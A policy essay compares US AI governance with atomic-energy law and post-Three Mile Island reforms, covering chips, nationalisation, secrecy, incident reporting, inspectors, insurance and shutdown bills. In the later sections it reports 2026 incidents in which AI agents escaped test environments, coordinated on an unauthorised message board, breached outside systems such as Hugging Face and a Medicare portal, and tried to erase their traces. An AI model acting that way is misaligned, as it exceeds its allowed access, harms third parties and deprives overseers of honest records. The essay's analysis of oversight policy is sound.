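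Every bomb needs its own fissionable material, but a trained model can be copied without the chips that trained it. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and anyone can copy them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission requires with how cheaply models spread once developers release the weights. Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their leading models, and the American government could not recall those copies by cutting off the chips the developers rent. Controls on chips would still limit how widely people could use large models, which need chips to run, but older or less specialised chips are often good enough.

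Freethink's *Governing AGI* gives some idea of how loosely chips and models are connected. In 2025 Chinese-made chips were reportedly about four years behind Nvidia's, while a Chinese AI executive said Chinese models were only three months behind American ones. Chinese developers were also using American chips, so the comparison makes Chinese chips look more capable than they were. Controlling chips can therefore cause delay, but it cannot give Congress the near-complete control of the technology that it had in 1946.

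### Ownership

In 1946 the government already owned the plants and the material, so the Act only had to move them from the Army to the AEC. Companies now own the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them. Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, concludes that the comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore "breaks down rather quickly". He is a former deputy energy secretary who admires much of what grew out of that project.

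The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It could mean that the government buys a company, seizes it, takes some of its shares or orders it to work on the government's terms.

Buying the leading AI developers would be extremely expensive. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* described Anthropic alone as a $380 billion company. That is more than ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. The government would also have to pay if it seized the companies, because the Constitution requires just compensation for private property that the government takes. The president would also need authorization from Congress. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* notes that the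 Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

Even a legal purchase of an AI company might fail, because the government could own the computers and weights and still lose the researchers who know how to build the next model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, emphasises this tacit knowledge, skill that people have never written down. Truman worried about the same kind of loss in October 1945, when the people who ran the atomic plants were preparing to leave.

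Ordering companies about is cheaper, and officials have tried it. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates three demands the government might make:

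- It can put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Officials do this regularly, and nobody disputes the power.
- It might demand the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use. The law is unclear, though its broad wording on allocating goods and services slightly favours the government.
- It might demand that the company retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This looks much more like ordering a new product, which the law does not clearly allow, and it could also violate the company's freedom of speech.

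All three would help the government obtain AI, but none would stop a company from giving it to other people. Preventing that was the whole purpose of the monopoly in 1946. Mark and Scher make a similar point about the 1950 law, which Congress wrote to secure supplies, not to restrict them. They conclude that broad control over the release of models would need a new act of Congress.

Shares would be easier to acquire, and both the government and OpenAI have shown interest. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading companies each give American sovereign funds a 5 per cent stake.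 The legal basis is uncertain. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon has bought stakes in other companies since 2025 without clearly identifying a law that lets it do so.

A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits, which fits Truman's description of atomic energy as the heritage of the people. The stake would not let the government stop a model's release. It might even make officials less willing to try, since the government would lose money if the model stayed off the market. The AEC had a comparable conflict because it had to both promote and regulate reactors.

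A milder plan would leave private ownership in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would have first access to the most advanced chips. Private developers could train their own models but would have a growing incentive to join, until perhaps one leading project remained instead of four. This arrangement is closer to how the AEC worked with its contractors. One drawback, according to the paper, is that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market.

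Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer had already objected, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), that every major technology eventually attracts calls for central control, always with the same argument. That history is a weak reason to reject the argument, since the argument was a good one in 1946. A better, practical objection is that Americans could still download foreign models if the government nationalised the American companies, whereas no American could get plutonium once Congress outlawed private ownership of it.

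### Secrecy

The Restricted Data rules were backed up by the shortage of fissionable material, because someone who learned how to build a bomb still could not do it without uranium-235 or plutonium. The secrecy was much less reliable. In a work on the Manhattan Project reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, an AI project's main ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. Mark and Scher suggest that the secrecy rules may deserve indirect credit for the lack of any known bomb outside government hands, but the difficulty of getting the material explains that at least as well.

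AI weights and methods pose different problems. Weights resemble a finished weapon more than a blueprint. After Klaus Fuchs passed on bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and chemical plants. A thief who copies a model's weights has a working product and needs only the computers to run it. Companies have good commercial reasons to guard their weights, but the law does not require it as it does for Restricted Data. The nearest federal measure was an export control on certain model weights, which the government created in January 2025 and said that May it would not enforce. BIS formally removed it in the November 2026 rule that also tightened access to chips.

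AI methods would be much harder to keep secret. Researchers have published the main ideas behind modern AI for decades, and the same techniques are used in translation, medicine and film editing. In 1946, Congress could define Restricted Data by naming a few subjects that almost nobody outside the government was working on. If Congress now classified every method for training models more efficiently, a student who improved a translation program could produce a state secret by accident. A narrower definition would miss discoveries that nobody expected to be dangerous.

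The First Amendment's protection of free speech would also limit these controls. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms but not weights. They rely on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Judges protected the source code because programmers read and discuss it, but they did not extend this protection to code written only for machines. People cannot read a model's billions of numbers as an argument, so weights look more like machine code. The comparison is sensible, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

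To stop someone from publishing a method, the government would need a prior restraint, an order against speech before it happens. Under the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, it would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Warren accepted such a claim against *The Progressive* in 1979, when the destructive power of hydrogen bombs was well known. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could meet the test for AI, because it had no comparable destruction to point to. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives the government more to cite, but nothing close to the harm a hydrogen bomb could do.

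Requiring approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher would want such a law to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let companies appeal to a court and make the government justify any refusal. They also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent. This suggests that judges might accept a licensing rule based on a future danger, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, more readily than a ban on publishing research.

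Enforcing such controls on AI would remain difficult. In 2023 an airman, Jack Teixeira, shared classified military documents in online chat rooms, although he had sworn to protect them. Most AI researchers have made no such promise, and many work outside the United States.

### Patents

In 1946 a patent application could reveal a secret, and a patent could let one company block an industry that taxpayers had paid to create. Congress therefore abolished some atomic patents and opened others to licensees.

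Patents have much less influence on who can build a frontier model. Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017 and later obtained a patent on it, but its rivals built their own transformers anyway. Developers protect their newest work mainly by keeping it secret, and US law already lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing it would endanger national security. Copying the 1946 Act's patent section would therefore abolish little. The section's purpose could matter again if a few companies controlled the chips or models that everyone else needed. The dispute in Congress would then be about access and prices, and Congress could draw on competition law instead of patent law.

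### Civilian control of private companies

In 1946, "civilian control" meant that civilian officials rather than military officers would run a programme the government already owned. Almost everyone who builds frontier AI today is a civilian, but they are not elected or confirmed by the Senate.

Gibbons criticises the nuclear comparison elsewhere but finds it helpful for thinking about decisions left to one person. An American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help others harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find most Americans uneasy with leaving the decision to one person. Gibbons thinks it is reasonable to worry about company heads in a similar way. Critics of the May-Johnson bill had the same fear about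 its powerful administrator, and Congress responded by creating a commission of five members whom the Senate had to confirm.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was unusual because a private company was trying to limit what the military did, and elected or appointed officials wanted it to stop. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, then decided that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed, in which Anthropic said the government had punished it for its views on AI safety and given it no hearing. In the paper's account, the government was controlling AI by choosing its suppliers instead of regulating from outside.

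Rozenshtein thinks Congress, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, should settle their dispute. Anthropic's supporters can argue that somebody should refuse to help with mass surveillance, while the Pentagon can argue that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. In 1946 Congress settled who would control atomic weapons by keeping them with the AEC unless the president ordered otherwise. A similar commission for AI would have no weapons or models of its own, so its power would depend entirely on rules for companies and the armed forces.

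### What the monopoly cost

The 1946 Act estranged Britain for twelve years but did not stop it from building a bomb. Export controls on AI chips have also caused friction with friendly countries. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide, and partners and allies protested along with the industry. The Trump administration abandoned that plan, but the November 2026 rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Many American-owned companies in those countries are exempt. Officials have a reason for the distinction, but a Singaporean company that has done nothing wrong may see it much as British scientists saw the 1946 Act.

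Controls on software have backfired on the United States. In the 1990s the government allowed companies to export only weak encryption. According to Freethink, companies did not want to maintain separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the weak version became the global default and left Americans less secure too.

The monopoly also kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues against one agency for every use of AI. It compares the AEC to an imaginary Department of Electricity that would have had to write rules for houses, aeroplanes and toasters, and notes that many energy analysts blame central regulation for the slow licensing of reactors. The electricity comparison is persuasive, because AI has at least as many uses. The reactor example is less persuasive, because falling demand and high interest rates caused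 much of the industry's decline, and critics usually accused the AEC of being too friendly to the industry.

The delay before 1954 probably did little harm. A government monopoly on AI would do much more harm, since businesses and ordinary people already depend on it.

### Whether the comparison helps

*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that history offers lessons but not blueprints. She also challenges the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where that line lay. Negotiators took years to draw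 it, so the lack of such a line in AI is not a reason to give up on drawing one.

Hatz accepts many of the differences but still finds the comparison useful because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can warn them off a policy that worked only because of some peculiarity of uranium. Hatz and Gibbons conflict less than they first appear to, because Gibbons objects to letting the comparison choose the policy, while Hatz mainly defends using it to test one.

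The most practical supporters of a nuclear model prefer the 1954 Act to the 1946 Act. Poneman wants comprehensive rules now because companies built the internet first and have struggled to add security since. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 law for allowing private development under a single federal regulator, and credits it with keeping the United States ahead in civilian and military uses. The article gives little attention to the regulator's conflict of interest, which Congress took twenty years to remove.

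The 1954 Act is also a difficult model for AI because it opened a government monopoly, and companies accepted licences to enter a business otherwise closed to them. AI companies already sell models and are building data centres, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they now have. They would have far more reason to fight it than the utilities did in 1954.

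## Whether the reforms after Three Mile Island could work on AI

The reforms after the Three Mile Island accident applied to reactors owned by private companies, so in that respect they suit AI better than the 1946 Act does. But nearly all of them relied on the NRC, which could already inspect a plant, fine its owner or shut it down. No federal agency has those powers over an AI developer. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are a useful test of the reforms because, like the accident, they began inside private companies and did much less harm than they could have.

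### Who could compel an inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Brad Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026), he writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to escape, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to erase the traces.

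OpenAI published its own report and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, write another. Carson objects that OpenAI decided whether and when the outsiders could investigate and how much they could examine. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, could subpoena witnesses. A company that chooses what outsiders see has little reason to show them a warning like Bert Dunn's memorandum, which Babcock & Wilcox ignored.

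Members of Congress have mostly sent letters about the AI incidents. On 3 August the House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). A week later 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests, and 22 wrote to Anthropic (Rozen, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). In September Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The inquiry began with 16 questions for Altman (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

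A company can answer a letter as vaguely as it likes. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party controls that power, so House Democrats could not use it in August. The Democrats will control it from January 2027. Prosecutors could demand the logs if they suspected a crime, and Hugging Face could demand them in a lawsuit, but neither would mainly be trying to work out how to prevent the next escape.

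In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the plant, its manufacturer, the regulator and the witnesses were all in the United States. Investigators in Australia or the United States would probably need the other country's help to compare the Medicare portal's records with OpenAI's.

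Engineers could still examine the damaged core at Three Mile Island years after the accident, but someone may delete an AI system's logs, and the developer may have changed the model by the time investigators ask to run it again. Carson therefore wants the law to make companies keep their logs. Investigators would also need the model itself and enough computing power to repeat the test, which probably means working on the company's machines.

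The government has tried a standing board for this kind of work, the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate serious hacks. The board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telephone networks. In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A statute would make the new board harder to abolish, but without subpoena power it would learn only what companies chose to tell it. The FRONTIER Act would not give its new under secretary that power either.

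### How soon companies would have to report

In 1980 Congress required reactor operators to notify the NRC immediately of a serious accident and ordered the agency to set up direct telephone lines to every plant. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argues that the United States has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with AI (Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). That is true of the federal government, though California already requires developers to report certain incidents to the state.

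The table compares the 1980 rule with the main proposals. Details of Moran's bill come from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and details of the Secure AI Development Act come from its sponsor, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner (Sen. Warner's office (2026)).

| Measure | Deadline for reporting | Related provision |
|---|---|---|
| NRC authorization act, 1980 | Immediately | The NRC could revoke the licence of an operator that failed to report |
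| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 15 days | The sponsors shortened the deadline in the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | 7 days, or sooner in urgent cases | The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about an imminent risk within 48 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if lives are at imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
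| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | None; reporting would be voluntary | Compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release |

Giving AI companies more than a few minutes to report an incident is reasonable. The NRC had engineers who could advise a plant during an accident, but the Commerce Department could do little with a telephone call about a model that its developer did not yet understand. A more serious weakness is when the reporting period begins. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring could discover a breach months late and still report it on time.

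The Medicare breach might not count as an incident under the bill, which covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, certain kinds of deception by a model, and "loss of control", which it does not define. An agent that breaks into a government portal has arguably escaped control, but a company's lawyers could reply that it was carrying out its task in a way nobody expected. Even if the breach did count, the reporting section would require the company to tell the Commerce Department but not the victim.

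Companies have exploited loose definitions before. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which reviewed nine American industries including nuclear power, cites state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent. The conferees of 1980 had tried to avoid such loopholes by choosing the broad word "accident".

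Wei and Heim also want AI companies to report near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a near miss, and both the manufacturer and an NRC inspector knew about it. Such reports are useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them.

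People report their own mistakes more readily to an agency that cannot punish them. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million confidential reports to a scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, who compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information.

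The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential and sensibly fines companies for failing to report an accident rather than for the accident itself. But state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, so companies might still be careful about what they admit. The fines are also modest for the largest developers. A company that hid an incident for ninety days would risk a fine of about $90 million. Any company in the bill's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, an average of at least $90 million every ten days.

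*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Carson's group, ARI, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This criticism is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could report an incident confidentially. But an engineer in Dunn's position would have no new protection against being fired for doing so.

### What an inspector would watch

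A resident inspector at a reactor can check a valve, read the logbook and see whether the operators are awake. An inspector at an AI company could make similar checks on people and procedures, such as whether monitoring is on, whether test machines can reach the internet, who reads the alerts and whether anyone has deleted the logs. The House Democrats' letter cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some of OpenAI's earlier tests.

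Judging whether the model itself was dangerous would be much harder. The NRC could require meters showing how close a reactor's water was to boiling because physicists knew exactly how water behaves under pressure. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. AI agents can also try to hide their actions, as OpenAI's agents did.

Inspectors who arrived only when a company was about to release a model would be too late. Carson points out that the most capable and dangerous models are the ones companies are still testing internally. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring the largest developers to hire a private verifier, licensed by the under secretary, with access to their records, staff and systems. The verifier would assess internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter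 to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

A developer in the middle tier would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan. The Kemeny Commission warned that companies and regulators could mistake compliance for safety, and relying on this audit would repeat that mistake if the plan was poor. Verifiers for the largest developers would have to judge whether those developers' plans were adequate.

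The developers would choose their own verifiers, while the government employs the NRC's resident inspectors. The under secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, but might not have enough staff to notice the problem. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The sponsors left both out of the bill. In 1980, by contrast, Congress raised the NRC's budget and paid for more resident inspectors.

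The bill also has nothing quite like a reactor licence. Large developers would have to register before developing or running frontier models, but registration would cover their owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The Secretary's emergency orders are closer to the NRC's power to close a plant. The Secretary could issue them only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident, and would have to lift them once the risk had passed. The Secretary could not use an emergency order to do what the NRC did at Three Mile Island, where it kept the undamaged reactor shut for six and a half years, largely because it distrusted the managers.

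### An INPO for AI

INPO had only a few dozen members. They seldom competed for customers, and the public judged them as a group. AI has even fewer companies, since roughly five developers would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, much as utilities feared in 1979. The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, which suggests that politicians already treat the companies as a group.

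Customers may not blame every AI developer for one company's accident. Someone who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, but a household on Long Island could not switch electricity suppliers. A developer could therefore gain from a rival's minor accident and suffer only from a terrible one. Competition would also make INPO's method awkward, because experts visiting from rival companies would see unreleased models and trade secrets. Independent evaluators could make the visits instead. In September Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to give such evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Unlike INPO, however, the evaluators could not make chief executives answer to a room of their peers.

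Antitrust law is another obstacle. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

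INPO never asked utilities to sell less electricity. AI companies that inspected one another's security would be on safer legal ground than companies that agreed to pause, but they could still get into legal trouble for punishing a member. A developer excluded for failing an inspection could claim that its rivals had conspired against it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for inspections, but probably not for a joint pause.

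The lack of a regulator is probably the bigger problem. INPO persuaded Peach Bottom's owner to replace its executives after the NRC had closed the plant. If an AI company ignored a private inspector, no federal agency could shut it down.

### Insurance against an AI catastrophe

A company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion caused a $100 billion disaster, its owners would lose no more than if the disaster had cost $10 billion, so they would have no financial reason to prevent the larger accident rather than the smaller one. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof.

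In an online essay, Aashish Reddy suggests that the Price-Anderson Act dealt with this problem in the nuclear industry. Private insurers pooled their money and sent engineers to inspect plants, and after a major accident every reactor's owner would have to contribute. Reddy attributes INPO's creation partly to these shared costs, but in 1979 they were too small to explain it.

Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The paper argues that insurers can improve safety most where the victims are not the company's customers, because customers can punish a bad product by leaving. Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare scheme were such victims, since neither had agreed to take part in the tasks OpenAI gave its agents. Trout wants Congress to make the few leading developers buy cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would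 buy it from one specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement with an in-house insurer.

Reddy doubts that insurers could set a sensible price yet. Reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier incidents gave insurers some data, whereas AI models change quickly and nobody knows how often they cause catastrophes. It would also be harder to prove that a model had caused, say, an epidemic if several people had acted between its answer and the outbreak. Reddy's point about price overstates how much the early nuclear insurers knew, since in 1957 they had almost no accident record.

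A few rich companies could share the costs of an AI disaster. Five AI companies would each have to promise $1.4 billion to match the roughly $7 billion that Congress arranged for nuclear accidents in 1988. They could probably afford it, and each would have a strong reason to care about the others' safety. But if Congress capped what companies could owe, as it did for nuclear accidents, the victims of a disaster that exceeded the cap would have to pay for the rest.

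### Emergency plans without a zone

The NRC could draw circles 10 and 50 miles around a reactor because radioactive material spreads from a known place. An AI agent can do harm on another continent, as the Medicare breach showed. Officials could plan by type of victim instead. Hospitals, banks and firms that host software could receive warnings and practise cutting off a hostile agent. Health authorities could prepare for an engineered disease without knowing who helped make it. They could copy much of the 1980 rules, which required named staff, tested communications and yearly exercises. A 15-minute warning would be harder, because the developer would first have to notice the problem.

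Congress would also have to decide who gives the orders. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would reserve these decisions for the Secretary of Commerce. Either arrangement would be better than the confused evacuation advice of 30 March 1979. But a shutdown order would not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers.

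Suffolk County could delay Shoreham because only public officials could legally direct traffic and clear the roads. No county has comparable power over an AI model. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules would also bind local governments but would not affect general laws, so local governments could presumably still use zoning to block data centres. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published by the Washington Examiner, includes a video about Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction in New York, the state that closed Shoreham. Such a ban may spare residents noise and higher electricity bills, but it cannot protect them from a model trained in another state. The people who could obstruct Shoreham were also the people it threatened, which would rarely be true of a data centre and the models trained there.

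### Backlash and over-regulation

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and hold the industry back for years. It notes that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide.

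Opinion did change, but the construction figure is a poor measure of the accident's effect, because American utilities had placed their last reactor orders of that era before it happened. CNAS also cites Germany, which closed its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, but the German parliament had first voted to phase them out in 2002.

Three Mile Island did not make Congress pass severe laws, partly because the NRC could write most of the new rules itself. After an AI disaster, Congress would have no such agency to rely on. It might do nothing for months, or pass a crude ban because it had no narrower tool ready. The July escapes provoked neither response. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited one of the escapes in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

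Others fear that an agency like the NRC would stop useful AI development before any disaster happened. The NRC went three decades without issuing a construction permit, but mainly because utilities had stopped ordering reactors. The agency did the most damage when it changed the requirements for half-built plants.

Delay could hurt an AI company more than a utility, because a model may be obsolete after a year's wait for a licence, while a reactor can still produce as much electricity as before. But developers can often change software much more cheaply than a utility can rebuild pipes and control rooms. Clear rules before training, with short deadlines for the regulator's decisions, would avoid most of the nuclear industry's trouble.

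The FRONTIER Act leans towards development. Its verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. A 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident is an expected loss of $100 million, which a popular model's benefits could easily exceed. A verifier could therefore approve a dangerous model because it was very useful, even if most of the benefit went to people who would not suffer in an accident. A reactor's construction permit, by contrast, required "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk.
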